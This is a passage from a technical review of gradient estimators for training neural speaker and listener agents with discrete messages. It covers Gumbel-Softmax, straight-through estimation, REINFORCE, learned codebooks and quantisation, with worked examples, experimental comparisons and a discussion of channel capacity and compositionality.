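During training, the listener receives the blend. Each symbol has a learned vector, called its embedding, and at temperature 1 the listener's input is 0.32 times the vector for *a*, plus 0.51 times the vector for *b*, plus 0.17 times the vector for *c*. *EGG* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019), which describes the toolkit on which Elberg and colleagues built their system, explains that for longer messages the blend also goes back into the speaker's recurrent network, which uses it to produce the next symbol. Every step is now differentiable, so ordinary backpropagation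 can train both networks together.

### What the temperature costs

Training on blends of symbols optimizes a slightly different objective from the intended one, in which the listener receives whole symbols. The gradient is therefore biased, meaning that even its average over many draws differs from the gradient of the discrete system. Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but makes individual estimates vary more.

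Suppose the speaker chooses between two symbols, *a* and *b*, with equal probability. The loss is 1 for *a*, 0 for *b*, and the share of *a* when the message is a blend. The true slope of the average loss with respect to the score of *a* is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The table gives the average of the Gumbel-Softmax estimates of this slope over all possible noise, and their standard deviation, which measures how much single estimates vary.

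| Temperature | Average estimate (true value 0.25) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.215 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.248 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.250 | 2.03 |

At temperature 1 the estimates vary little but are a third too small. At 0.01 their average is right, but about 98 draws in 100 give a slope below 1, most of them close to zero, and the rest can reach 25. The large slopes arise when the noise leaves the two symbols almost tied. A speaker training at this temperature would get almost no signal from most messages and occasionally a very large gradient. Havrylov and Titov describe the same problem as a vanishing gradient, because the softmax's slope gets closer to the hard choice's slope of zero as it imitates that choice better.

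Errors can also build up when one draw feeds into the next, as symbols do in a recurrent speaker. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) measures this in simulations that make random choices at every step. At temperature 1, the gradient estimates had low variance, but their bias grew with each time step. A temperature of 0.5 kept both variance and bias small throughout. That value may not carry over to communication games, though a ten-symbol message is also a sequence of draws in which each depends on the earlier ones.

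Theory gives only loose guidance on the right temperature. Maddison and colleagues show that for a vocabulary of *n* symbols, relaxed samples never cluster around a blend of symbols when the temperature is below 1/(n − 1). For the 15 symbols of Elberg and colleagues, this threshold is about 0.07. Maddison and colleagues call the rule conservative, and the best temperatures in their experiments were much higher, at 1 for four symbols and 2/3 for eight. They kept the temperature fixed during training. Jang and colleagues instead start with a high temperature and gradually lower it (annealing), so that gradients are smooth early in training and messages are nearly discrete later.

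### The leak

A blend can carry more information than a single symbol, because the listener could interpret shares of 0.6 and 0.4 differently from shares of 0.9 and 0.1. Noise scrambles the shares, but at a high temperature the speaker can make its score differences large enough to outweigh it. At a temperature of 10, score differences ten times as large as at a temperature of 1 give the same blend with a tenth of the noise. To send 0.6 of *a* and 0.4 of *b*, the speaker sets the score of *a* about 4 above that of *b*, and the share of *a* then typically lands between 0.56 and 0.64. At a temperature of 0.1, the same noise would swing the share between nearly 0 and nearly 1.

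The training loss doesn't discourage the speaker from encoding information in the symbol weights, since finer-grained messages improve reconstruction. Suppose the speaker learns to put a weight of 0.9 on *a* for a large cube and 0.6 for a small one. When the channel becomes discrete at test time, both messages become *a*, and the listener can no longer tell the cubes apart.

Havrylov and Titov saw communication success fall by up to 20% when they switched from relaxed messages in training to discrete ones at test. Another reason they give for the drop is that a recurrent listener updates its memory after every symbol, so inputs unlike those it trained on can cause errors that grow along the message. Maddison and colleagues found the same kind of gap in image networks with binary hidden units. Above a certain temperature, the units settled on intermediate values, and rounding them hurt performance.

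The leak does not always hurt performance this much. Jang and colleagues trained variational autoencoders on handwritten digits, using a hidden code of 20 variables that each take one of ten values. This is in effect a 20-symbol message from a speaker that chooses all its symbols at once. They lowered the temperature from 1 to no less than 0.5 during training and evaluated the networks with discrete codes. The relaxed version had a loss of 101.5, against 107.8 for the straight-through version, which sends whole symbols during training as well as evaluation. Training on blends evidently did little harm in this case. This may be partly because their network was not recurrent, and the falling temperature would have reduced the leak before training ended.

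### Sending whole symbols: the straight-through estimator

The straight-through Gumbel-Softmax estimator closes the leak by using the blend only for the gradient. The listener always receives a whole symbol. In pseudocode, for one position of the message:

```
scores = speaker(image)              # one log-probability per symbol
u      = random numbers in (0, 1)    # one per symbol
noise  = -log(-log(u))
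soft   = softmax((scores + noise) / temperature)
hard   = one_hot(argmax(soft))       # all zeros except a 1 for the winner
symbol = hard + soft - stop_gradient(soft)
loss   = listener_loss(symbol, image)
```

The second-to-last line uses `stop_gradient`, which returns its input unchanged but makes backpropagation treat it as a constant. In the forward pass, the two copies of `soft` cancel, so `symbol` equals `hard`. In the backward pass, `hard` and the stopped copy of `soft` contribute no gradient, so the gradient passes through the other copy as if the listener had received the blend.

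With the earlier noise and a temperature of 1, the listener gets (0, 1, 0), which is *b*. Suppose backpropagation through the listener then gives slopes of −1, 0 and 0.5 for the three entries, so a little more *a* in the input would have reduced the loss and a little more *c* would have raised it. Passing these slopes back through the softmax gives −0.24, 0.12 and 0.12 for the speaker's three scores. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it raises the score of *a*, even though the speaker sent *b*, and lowers the other two. REINFORCE, the main alternative, uses only the loss from the message that was sent, so the speaker would have to send *a* to learn about it.

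The temperature no longer affects what the listener receives, but it still sets the size of the gradient. Havrylov and Titov note that this allows fairly high temperatures, which usually speed up learning.

### Why the straight-through gradient is biased

The slopes above describe how the loss would change if the listener received slightly more of *a*. But the speaker can only switch entirely from *b* to *a*, and the loss may curve in between.

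For an example where the difference matters, suppose the vocabulary is *a* and *b* and the loss is (x − 0.4)², where *x* is the share of *a*. The loss is 0.36 for *a* and 0.16 for *b*, so the speaker should always send *b*. The slope of the loss is 1.2 at *a* and −0.8 at *b*. The original straight-through estimator, which uses the speaker's plain probabilities in the backward pass without Gumbel noise, averages these slopes by how often the speaker sends each symbol. If the speaker sends *a* 10% of the time, the average is 0.1 × 1.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.6. Because this is negative, gradient descent makes the speaker send *a* more often, which is wrong. Training would settle where the average slope is zero, at 40% *a*, with an average loss of 0.24 instead of 0.16. The best blend is *x* = 0.4, but a discrete message can only have *x* = 0 or *x* = 1.

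If the loss were a straight line between the two symbols, the slope at either end would predict the effect of switching, and this estimator would be exact. The Gumbel version also has error from the mismatch between the embedding of the hard symbol and that of the blend. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), on image generators that produce discrete codes, proves that the bias grows in proportion to this mismatch. The mismatch remains even when the speaker is nearly certain of its choice. The noise adds some bias too, since the average blend differs from the speaker's probabilities at any temperature above zero. Wang and Bui describe the same trade-off as for the relaxed version, with a small temperature giving low bias but high variance.

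### Havrylov and Titov's comparison

Havrylov and Titov's 2017 experiment is the usual evidence that a biased gradient is good enough in practice. They used photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO collection, with more than 74,000 for training, 8,000 for validation and 40,000 for testing. A pretrained image network turned each photograph into a list of features. The speaker, an LSTM, saw only the target photograph and sent a message of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000. The listener, another LSTM, had to find the target among 127 other photographs, where random guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time.

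They trained this system with the straight-through estimator and with REINFORCE, for a range of maximum message lengths. For REINFORCE, they subtracted a running average from the learning signal, rescaled the signal to a steady size and tuned the learning rate, but they used a standard learning rate for the straight-through system without tuning it.

The straight-through system communicated more successfully at every maximum message length except one symbol, and REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates to converge. Longer messages made straight-through training faster, which surprised Havrylov and Titov because the number of possible messages grows exponentially with length. With REINFORCE, training speed showed no clear trend with message length. In one set of results, a system trained without help from human language found the right photograph 95.65% of the time after 27,600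 updates.

With one-symbol messages, REINFORCE did better. Havrylov and Titov suggest that an unbiased gradient may matter more than a low-variance one in such an easy setting. This fits how the methods scale, since a noisy estimate hurts less when there are only 10,000 possible messages instead of 10,000¹⁴.

They found the best fixed temperature, 1.2, by searching between 0.5 and 2.0. They also tried letting the speaker set its own temperature at every step, with a small added layer that computes

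1/τ = log(1 + exp(w·h)) + τ₀

where *h* is the speaker's hidden state, *w* is a list of learned weights and τ₀ is a constant that limits how high the temperature can go. The learned temperature improved success by only 0.8% on average. Its main benefit was to save the search, because results hardly depended on τ₀ as long as it stayed below 1.

Havrylov and Titov also tested the biased gradient directly. If the estimated direction and the true gradient form an acute angle, a small enough step against the estimate reduces the loss. Older theory shows that, under certain conditions on the learning rate, methods whose steps always have this property converge to a point where the true gradient is zero. Havrylov and Titov couldn't compute the true gradient, but they could check whether the angle was acute. They moved all the weights slightly along the estimated direction and slightly against it,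 then compared the two losses, using the same Gumbel noise both times so that differences in noise wouldn't affect the comparison. After 400 updates, the angle was acute in more than 99% of cases.

This is good evidence that the bias does not push training in the wrong direction in this game, unlike in the example with (x − 0.4)². It is weaker evidence about efficiency, because an angle of 85 degrees passes the test just as an angle of 5 degrees does. The result also depends on the loss and the networks, so the test would need to be repeated for a listener that rebuilds pixels.

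Other comparisons also mostly favor Gumbel-Softmax over REINFORCE. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019) trained networks to pass on an eight-bit number with one symbol from a vocabulary of 1,024. Across many settings and random starts, more than half of the runs with relaxed Gumbel-Softmax messages succeeded, compared with about 20% with REINFORCE. The REINFORCE runs used a harsher loss, which gave credit only when all eight bits were right, so the estimator may not explain the whole gap. On a harder task with pairs of handwritten digits, only Gumbel-Softmax succeeded consistently, in about 80% of runs.

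Maddison and colleagues had more mixed results when they compared relaxed samples with a REINFORCE method that used learned corrections to reduce its variance. On models of handwritten digits with one layer of two-valued hidden units, the relaxation did worse when the connections were linear, with a test loss of 107.3 against 104.4, and better when they were non-linear, with 92.1 against 93.8. A well-tuned REINFORCE can therefore compete, at least when the code is not a sequence. Much of the appeal of Gumbel-Softmax is that it works reasonably well without that tuning, and *Emergent Quantized Communication* (2022) called it the default in the field.

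### Keeping training stable

Recent systems differ widely in how they set the temperature, and many keep it fixed. *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2017) used a temperature of 1 without annealing, and *Cognitively-Inspired Emergent Communication via Knowledge Graphs for Assisting the Visually Impaired* (2025) does the same. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) uses 1.5 with a vocabulary of 128. Kharitonov and colleagues found that lower temperatures consistently led to messages carrying less information beyond what the task required.

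When researchers do anneal the temperature, the length of the schedule can matter more than its shape. Jang and colleagues set the temperature at training step *t* to the larger of 0.5 and exp(−rt), where *r* was 0.0001 or 0.00001, so it reached its floor after about 7,000 or 69,000 steps. They report that a variety of schedules worked well. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) includes an example of a schedule that was too short. One part of its system writes a program in discrete tokens and another executes it, much like a speaker and a listener. Each training run lasted 100,000 steps.

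| Steps spent lowering the temperature | Accuracy (average of three runs) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00 |
| 5,000 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 |
| 20,000 to 100,000 | 1.00 |

A run that became nearly discrete after 1,000 steps never recovered, even with 99,000 steps left. This probably happened before its tokens had acquired meanings, leaving almost no gradient to change them. Once annealing was long enough to avoid this failure, making it ten times longer made no difference. The length needed probably depends on the task, so this result is better evidence for erring on the side of longer annealing than for any particular number of steps.

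A second failure is vocabulary collapse, in which the speaker uses very few of its symbols. Kaszyński (2026), in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, guards against it in a system whose speakers watch videos of balls and send two symbols from a vocabulary of five, with a separate head for each position. The temperature falls from 2.0 to 0.5. The program also monitors the entropy of each head's symbols, which is highest when all five are equally likely and zero when the head always sends the same one. If the entropy drops below a tenth of its maximum, which happens when one symbol takes up about 97% of the probability, an extra loss term rewards more varied choices. Leaving the term off otherwise avoids a constant push towards randomness, which would work against a precise code.

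Kaszyński also limits the overall size of each gradient to 1.0, a standard precaution called gradient clipping, to deal with instabilities that he attributes to Gumbel-Softmax. Clipping probably helps because near-ties at low temperatures produce rare but very large slopes, as in the two-symbol calculation above. Elberg and colleagues found training unstable on MPI3D, a set of pictures of a robot arm, so they cut the learning rate to a tenth of the rate they used for Shapes3D. They also needed fairly small batches for training to converge when they trained the speaker and listener jointly.

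### Newer estimators

Research since 2017 has tried to reduce the bias and variance of the straight-through estimator without running the listener more than once. The Gumbel-Rao estimator of 2021 draws a symbol, then samples several sets of noise that would all have led to that symbol and averages their backward slopes. The listener runs only once because the message is the same each time. In principle, this reduces the variance without changing the average estimate, although Wang and Bui estimate that it takes around three times as much computation as the simpler methods.

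ReinMax, from 2023, is designed to reduce this bias. The straight-through estimator predicts the effect of switching symbols from the slope of the loss at one end, while ReinMax in effect uses the mean of the slopes at both ends. In the example with (x − 0.4)², that mean is (1.2 − 0.8)/2 = 0.2, exactly the difference between the loss for *a* and the loss for *b*. ReinMax is exact whenever the loss is quadratic, and usually more accurate than the straight-through estimator when it isn't.

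The improvement comes with noisier gradient estimates. Wang and Bui trained a variational autoencoder with a small discrete code, four variables with eight values each, and drew 1,024 gradient estimates for the same batch of data. The standard deviation was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the straight-through estimator. They traced the extra noise to one term that depends on the random symbol. When they replaced that symbol with the speaker's most probable one, the standard deviation fell to 2.9, but the bias rose so much that the method no longer worked. Their two new estimators reduce the noise in this term in other ways. ReinMax-Rao applies Gumbel-Rao averaging to it. ReinMax-CV subtracts a related quantity with similar random errors, which cancels much of the noise, and adds back an estimate of that quantity's average. Both produced better autoencoders than ReinMax.

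In these tests the encoder drew each variable independently, as a parallel speaker does, so the gain may not carry over to a ten-symbol message from a recurrent speaker. Better estimators also leave two limits that *Emergent Quantized Communication* attributes to Gumbel-Softmax itself. Its one-hot vectors restrict capacity, and its sampling makes optimisation less accurate and increases the computation needed. A learned codebook avoids the sampling by mapping a continuous vector to the nearest entry in a table, which serves as the symbol.

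## REINFORCE and learned codebooks as alternatives

REINFORCE trains the speaker without a gradient through the message. It samples a message, measures the listener's loss, and uses that loss to adjust the probability of sending the message again. A learned codebook passes a gradient through the message but selects the message without random sampling.

### Learning from the loss alone

For a picture *x*, let f(m) be the loss when the listener reads message *m*. The average loss is

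average loss = Σ P(m|x) f(m)

where the sum runs over all possible messages. Write ∇ for the slopes with respect to the speaker's weights. The rule for the slope of a logarithm gives ∇P = P ∇log P, so the gradient of the average loss is

Σ P(m|x) f(m) ∇log P(m|x)

This is again an average over the messages the speaker would send, so the program can draw one message, run the listener once and use f(m) ∇log P(m|x) as its estimate. The estimate is unbiased because its expected value is exactly the gradient above. Kharitonov and colleagues point out in their paper on the EGG toolkit that the method works even when the loss has no slope, as with a score of 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, because it uses only the value of the loss.

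The estimate is noisy because REINFORCE uses the same loss to train every symbol in a message. The log-probability of a message is the sum of the log-probabilities of its symbols, and REINFORCE multiplies every term of that sum by the loss for the whole message. If ten symbols contribute equally and independently to the variation in the loss, nine tenths of the variation in the signal for the first symbol comes from the other nine. This noise averages out only over many draws, and there are |V|^L possible messages. The system of Elberg and colleagues has 577 billion, so a million draws would try at most about two in every million.

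### Three repairs

The simplest fix is to subtract a baseline *b* from the loss and use (f(m) − b) ∇log P(m|x), which can greatly reduce the noise. The average doesn't change, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and so the average of ∇log P is zero.

The speaker from the previous section sends *a*, *b* and *c* with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the listener's losses for these messages are 5, 4 and 6, the speaker should learn to send *b*, which gives the lowest loss. The table shows the estimated slope for *b*'s score after each possible draw. Gradient descent raises the score when the slope is negative.

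| Symbol drawn | Loss | Slope for *b*, no baseline | Slope for *b*, baseline of 4.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 5 | −1.5 | −0.03 |
| *b* | 4 | 2.8 | −0.63 |
| *c* | 6 | −1.8 | −0.33 |
| Average | 4.9 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Standard deviation | | 2.01 | 0.26 |

Without a baseline, every draw lowers the score of the symbol the speaker sent, even if it was *b*. The score of *b* rises on average only because draws of the other two symbols lower their scores more. With the average loss as the baseline, every draw moves the scores in the right direction. EGG's baseline is a running mean of recent losses over all pictures. Some noise remains because a hard picture has a loss above this mean whatever the speaker sends.

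The second repair, an entropy bonus, keeps the speaker trying different symbols. REINFORCE provides no information about symbols the speaker never sends, so a speaker that becomes certain too early stays with its first choice. The bonus lowers the loss when the speaker's probabilities are spread out, which also changes the objective by rewarding randomness. In their entropy study, Kharitonov and colleagues found that a small bonus was crucial for success, but a large one prevented the networks from communicating at all.

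The third repair concerns the listener. In plain REINFORCE, the listener also draws its answer at random and learns from the same single number. But the listener's own calculation is differentiable once the message is fixed, so nothing prevents ordinary backpropagation there. The hybrid method minimises

f(m) + stop_gradient(f(m) − b) × log P(m|x)

The first term trains the listener by backpropagation but gives the speaker no gradient, because the message consists of discrete symbols. The second term trains the speaker by REINFORCE, since the bracket under the stop-gradient acts as a constant.

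In the eight-bit number game of Kharitonov and colleagues, the hybrid and Gumbel-Softmax each succeeded in more than half of their runs, and both did much better than plain REINFORCE. The harsher loss in the plain runs may again explain part of the gap. Both REINFORCE variants also had hidden layers three times as large as those of the Gumbel-Softmax networks and trained for up to 1,000 passes through the data instead of 250. For messages of several symbols, Kharitonov and colleagues chose the hybrid because it converged fastest.

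REINFORCE can be enough when the channel is small. The EGG paper includes an autoencoder for handwritten digits whose speaker sends at most two symbols from a vocabulary of ten. One symbol marks the end of the message, so there are 91 possible messages. After 15 passes through the data, the first symbol mostly indicated which digit to draw. Depending on the first symbol, the second either had no effect or changed the digit's style. When the first symbol was 7, for instance, the second set the slant of a handwritten 1. The paper doesn't compare this result with a Gumbel-Softmax version.

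### Looking up the nearest codebook entry

Vector quantisation became popular through a 2017 image generator, the VQ-VAE. For one position of the message, it works like this:

```
z    = speaker(image)                     # a vector of real numbers
k    = index of the entry nearest to z    # the symbol
w    = codebook[k]
sent = z + stop_gradient(w - z)           # equals w going forward
loss = listener_loss(sent, image)
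     + squared_distance(stop_gradient(z), w)
     + beta * squared_distance(z, stop_gradient(w))
```

Suppose the codebook has three entries, *a* at (0, 0), *b* at (1, 0) and *c* at (0, 1), and the speaker produces *z* = (0.8, 0.3). The squared distances are 0.73, 0.13 and 1.13, so the symbol is *b* and the listener receives (1, 0).

The last two lines of the loss are the codebook loss. Both measure the same distance, here 0.13, but each trains a different part. In the first, *z* is treated as a constant, so training moves the entry towards the speaker's vector. With a learning rate of 0.1, *b* moves to (0.96, 0.06). In the second, often called the commitment loss, the entry is the constant, so training moves the speaker's vector towards the entry, with a strength set by beta. *CtD* tried beta values from 0.1 to 1.0 and found no significant difference.

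The speaker gets information about which symbol would have served the listener better only through the straight-through copy in the fourth line, which passes the listener's slopes at (1, 0) to *z* unchanged. If those slopes are 0.5 and −1, gradient descent lowers the first number of *z* and raises the second. Once the second exceeds the first, *c* becomes the nearest entry and the symbol changes.

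The copy is biased for the same reason as the straight-through Gumbel-Softmax estimator. The listener's slopes are also computed at (1, 0) rather than at (0.8, 0.3), but the commitment loss keeps this mismatch small. Without Gumbel noise, a given picture always produces the same message at a given stage of training.

Gumbel-Softmax can also be used to train a codebook. *DiVeQ* (2025) lists it among the established methods, and *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) describes the procedure. Gumbel noise helps pick an entry, the entry's vector is passed forward, and the backward pass uses the Gumbel-Softmax gradient.

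Codebooks have their own form of vocabulary collapse. Only the chosen entry learns, so an entry that starts far from all the speaker's vectors may never be chosen and never move. The usual remedy is to track how often the speaker uses each entry and move neglected ones to where its vectors lie. *CtD* does this, but the remedy can produce synonyms. In one experiment, where the message had to name a single digit, ten codebook entries gave perfect accuracy and a perfect match between symbols and digits. With 20 entries, accuracy stayed at 99.9%, but the speaker had several symbols for the same digit, and a one-to-one pairing of symbols with digits accounted for only 67% of uses. A plain codebook, which leaves neglected entries alone, avoided these synonyms with 20 entries but reached only 34% accuracy with 15.

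### Rounding numbers instead of choosing symbols

In *Emergent Quantized Communication*, Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov proposed a simpler way to make a message discrete. The speaker produces a vector of, say, 100 real numbers for each position of the message. The program rescales them to lie between 0 and 1 and rounds each to one of a few evenly spaced levels, so that 0.37 becomes 0.4 if the levels are a tenth apart. The backward pass ignores the rounding.

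Carmeli and colleagues call each rounded number a symbol and the whole vector a word. A vector of 100 numbers with ten levels each allows 10¹⁰⁰ words, whereas a Gumbel-Softmax channel with a vocabulary of 100 allows 100 at each position. *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* describes the same idea under the name finite scalar quantisation, as an alternative to codebooks that tend to collapse.

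Adding noise can remove the bias from rounding. *Learning what to say and how precisely* (2025) analyses a scheme in which the speaker adds a random number to each value before rounding, and the listener subtracts the same number afterwards. Suppose the rounding cells are 0.1 wide, the value is 0.37 and the noise is 0.02. The sum, 0.39, falls in the cell from 0.3 to 0.4, so the listener takes the centre, 0.35, subtracts 0.02 and gets 0.33, an error of −0.04. The paper proves that over all possible noise the error is uniform between −0.05 and 0.05 and independent of the original value. From the listener's side, the channel therefore behaves like one that adds random noise to a continuous number, for which the straight-through gradient is correct on average. The scheme requires the speaker and listener to share their random numbers.

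### Quantised messages against Gumbel-Softmax

Carmeli and colleagues compared their quantised channel with Gumbel-Softmax and with continuous messages in four games. Three were discrimination games, one with objects that had four attributes of ten values each, one with photographs, and one with questions that customers had sent to a bank. In the fourth, the listener chose the intent behind a bank question from a list of 77. They searched extensively for the best Gumbel-Softmax vocabulary and message length, and ran everything three times. The table gives accuracy with the largest number of candidates and six-position messages.

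| Game | Candidates | Continuous | Gumbel-Softmax | Quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 10,000 | 100% | 15.2% | 100% |
| Photographs | 100 | 67.5% | 3.3% | 67.3% |
| Bank questions | 77 | 98.9% | 6.8% | 98.9% |
| Intents | 77 | 92.0% | 46.0% | 92.0% |

The quantised channel matched the continuous one throughout, and rounding during training made almost no difference compared with rounding only at test time.

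However, the channels had very different capacities. With one-position messages, Gumbel-Softmax scored 0.8% on the objects, but it had 100 messages for 10,000 objects, so even perfect networks would have scored only about 1%. The quantised channel had 10¹⁰⁰ messages, so rounding barely restricted it. Its success mostly confirms that a nearly continuous channel is easy to train.

Capacity doesn't fully explain the results. On the objects, the six-position Gumbel-Softmax channel had a million possible messages, and the speaker used 948 different ones for 1,000 test objects, yet the listener was usually wrong. Accuracy also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Carmeli and colleagues blame the difficulty of training recurrent networks with discrete messages. The leak may have contributed, because these networks trained on blends. The straight-through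 version did worse, so the researchers left it out.

The intent game comes closest to a fair test. A quantised channel with one position of ten binary numbers, which allows only 1,024 possible messages, reached 91%, while Gumbel-Softmax reached 46% with a million possible messages.

The same three researchers later compared the methods at similar capacities in *CtD*. Their speaker saw 20 targets that shared a combination of properties, such as several red triangles, and the listener had to find one such target among 20 wrong candidates. Each message had one position per property. On the objects, Gumbel-Softmax and a learned codebook each had 50 symbols, and the quantised channel had 64, each made of six binary numbers. The test combinations had not occurred in training. *CtD* mainly proposes a two-step training method, but the table shows the runs without it.

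| Data | Gumbel-Softmax | Quantised | Codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects with five attributes | 99.3% | 93.2% | 27.3% |
| Coloured shapes | 23.0% | 41.3% | 21.3% |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 36.0% | 29.4% | 42.2% |
| Photographs of everyday objects | 44.2% | 57.1% | 63.4% |

The large advantage of the quantised channel disappears, and each method performs best at least once. Part of the change comes from the easier task, since Gumbel-Softmax had also reached 97.4% on objects in the 2022 experiment when there were only ten candidates. The codebook did poorly on the objects because its commitment loss never converged.

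### Codebooks, REINFORCE and practice alone

In *VQEL*, Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave every method the same channel, with four symbols from a vocabulary of ten, the same number of weights, and 100 passes through the data. In their discrimination game, the listener chose among 100 candidates.

In the first phase of their own method, the speaker network describes an input to itself for 50 passes, using a codebook so that gradients can flow all the way through. It then trains for 50 passes with a separate listener, which receives only the symbols, not the codebook's vectors. Because no gradient can pass from the listener back to the speaker, this phase uses REINFORCE. The table gives average accuracy on test inputs, which for the coloured shapes are held-out combinations.

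| Data | Gumbel-Softmax (straight-through) | REINFORCE | Codebook without solo phase | Codebook with solo phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects with four attributes | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Coloured shapes | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| White shapes varying in size, angle and position | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Faces | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

REINFORCE did better than Gumbel-Softmax on all three kinds of picture, whereas Havrylov and Titov found the reverse with longer messages. Their channel allowed up to about 10⁵⁶ messages, compared with 10,000 here. Channel size is a plausible reason for the difference, since REINFORCE also did better in their experiments when messages were one symbol long.

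REINFORCE was unstable on the attribute lists, where some runs found a workable code and others collapsed. Its standard deviation across random starts was 0.21, compared with 0.01 for Gumbel-Softmax. Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah suggest that similar pictures help the speaker generalise from one message to the next, whereas lists of arbitrary values lack this gradual similarity.

The codebook helped reliably only after the solo phase. Without that phase, the speaker had to learn both the codebook entries and their meanings from REINFORCE's noisy signal alone, and accuracy on the lists fell to 0.28. A Gumbel-Softmax speaker given the same solo phase did not improve. The codebook seems to help because the speaker can first settle its code using discrete symbols and a usable gradient, then use the same symbols with a real listener.

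### Does the estimator change the code?

The estimator affects how much of the vocabulary the speaker uses. On the attribute lists, REINFORCE speakers used 47% of their ten symbols and Gumbel-Softmax speakers used 93%. Codebook speakers used all their symbols on every dataset. When Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah raised the vocabulary to as many as 100 symbols on the coloured shapes, the share fell for REINFORCE and Gumbel-Softmax, but codebook speakers still used every symbol. In *CtD*, Gumbel-Softmax speakers used about two thirds of their symbols on average.

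There is much less evidence that the estimator affects structure. Across the four methods in Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah's table, topographic similarity ranged from 0.14 to 0.22 on the attribute lists and from 0.01 to 0.05 on the coloured shapes, and no method was consistently highest. The codebook without a solo phase scored highest on the lists but had the lowest accuracy. Rita and colleagues raised the same score from 0.22 to 0.42 on their own attribute lists by resetting the listener, a larger change than any difference between these estimators.

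The codebook speakers did show some regularity in individual symbols. On the coloured shapes, for example, one symbol appeared in the second position of about 40% of the messages for blue shapes. The other methods' symbols showed no pattern this clear. But the symbol was used too inconsistently to count as a word for blue, and similarity scores of 0.05 suggest that the messages overall remained mostly arbitrary.

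*CtD* supports the same conclusion with a different measure, which pairs each symbol with one property and counts how often the pairing holds. A perfectly compositional code scores 1. On the objects with five attributes, Gumbel-Softmax and the quantised channel both scored 0.23 and the codebook scored 0.26, although their accuracies ranged from 27% to 99%. Gumbel-Softmax scored highest on the digit pairs and the quantised channel on the photographs. The digit test had only 15 different combinations, so a gap between scores on that test is weak evidence for any method.

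Kharitonov and colleagues also found that the training method made little difference to how much information the messages carried. In the number game, they showed the listener some of the eight bits directly. Successful speakers trained with Gumbel-Softmax, REINFORCE or the hybrid all sent little more than the missing bits.

Whether messages are discrete may matter more than the method used to pass gradients through them. Kaszyński replaced the Gumbel-Softmax symbols in his system with an equal number of continuous values and trained each version from 20 random starts. Accuracy on held-out cases was comparable, but training collapsed in 5 of the 20 continuous runs and in none of the discrete ones. The continuous messages also separated the physical properties less cleanly, which he measured by blanking out parts of a message and checking which judgements got worse. His system repeatedly retrained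 its listeners, which itself favours structured codes, so the result may not hold for two networks that simply train together.

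## How much the channel can carry and how much the agents use

### Counting the bits

Most speakers have far more messages available than they need. There are |V|^L possible messages of *L* symbols from a vocabulary *V*, so the channel's capacity is L × log₂|V| bits. Giving each of *N* inputs its own message takes at least log₂ N bits. For the nine coloured shapes and their two-symbol messages, both numbers are 3.17 bits, so a lossless code has to use every message exactly once.

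Havrylov and Titov's channel is much wider. Fourteen symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry about 186 bits, while identifying one of their 74,000 training photographs takes about 16 bits, which two symbols could carry.

A discrimination game can need even less channel capacity. If an ideal speaker sent one symbol per message and spread the photographs evenly over the 10,000 symbols, at least one of the 127 wrong candidates would share the target's symbol in about 1.3% of rounds, so the listener would be right more than 99% of the time. Real networks reached only about 60% accuracy with one symbol, but Zhang (2024), in *A Combinatorial Approach to Neural Emergent Communication*, notes that Havrylov and Titov's results hardly improved with messages longer than two symbols.

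Zhang attributes this to the photographs. Random candidates mostly show different kinds of object, so a symbol for the kind usually identifies the target, and one more symbol separates two pictures of the same kind. To test this, Zhang generated artificial objects with 20 attributes of four values each. For each target, a program searched for the smallest set of its attribute values that no wrong candidate shared in full. Every target needed two values in one dataset and three in the other. Two-symbol messages fell about 25 points short of the best accuracy in the first dataset and about 50 points short in the second. The choice of candidates can therefore keep the useful length of a message well below what the channel allows.

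### Why a narrow channel might produce structure

An old hypothesis holds that a narrow channel forces codes to be compositional. Nowak and Krakauer proposed in 1999 that limited capacity is an important condition for compositionality. Kottur and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with neural networks in 2017, when agents with a large vocabulary used single symbols to label whole objects.

The nine shapes show why this is plausible. With nine symbols, the speaker can name each object with a single symbol, but with three it has to combine and reuse them. A narrow channel also leaves fewer arbitrary codes to choose from. With three symbols and two positions, one lossless code in 5,040 is compositional. A fourth symbol raises the number of messages to 16 and the number of lossless codes to about 4.2 billion, of which only 1,152, or about one in 3.6 million, are compositional.

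But a speaker can reuse symbols without reusing them systematically, as in the holistic code for the nine shapes, which also has three symbols in two positions. A compositional code can need a wider channel than a holistic one. Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, give the example of five colours and five shapes sent in binary. Arbitrary labels for the 25 objects take 5 bits, while separate codes for colour and shape take 3 bits each, or 6 in total. The compositional code saves memory, because a network has to store 10 associations rather than 25. By this argument, limiting the size of the network should encourage compositional structure more than limiting the channel.

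### When the channel is too tight

In their 2020 reconstruction experiments, Chaabouni and colleagues tried channels of many sizes. The inputs had two to four attributes, with 4 to 100 values each, and a run counted as successful if the networks got more than 99.9% of the training inputs right. Networks handled new combinations well when the input type had at least 625 combinations. For input types in that range, the smallest channel with a successful run had, on average, 5.9 times as many possible messages as there were inputs, with a standard deviation of 4.4.

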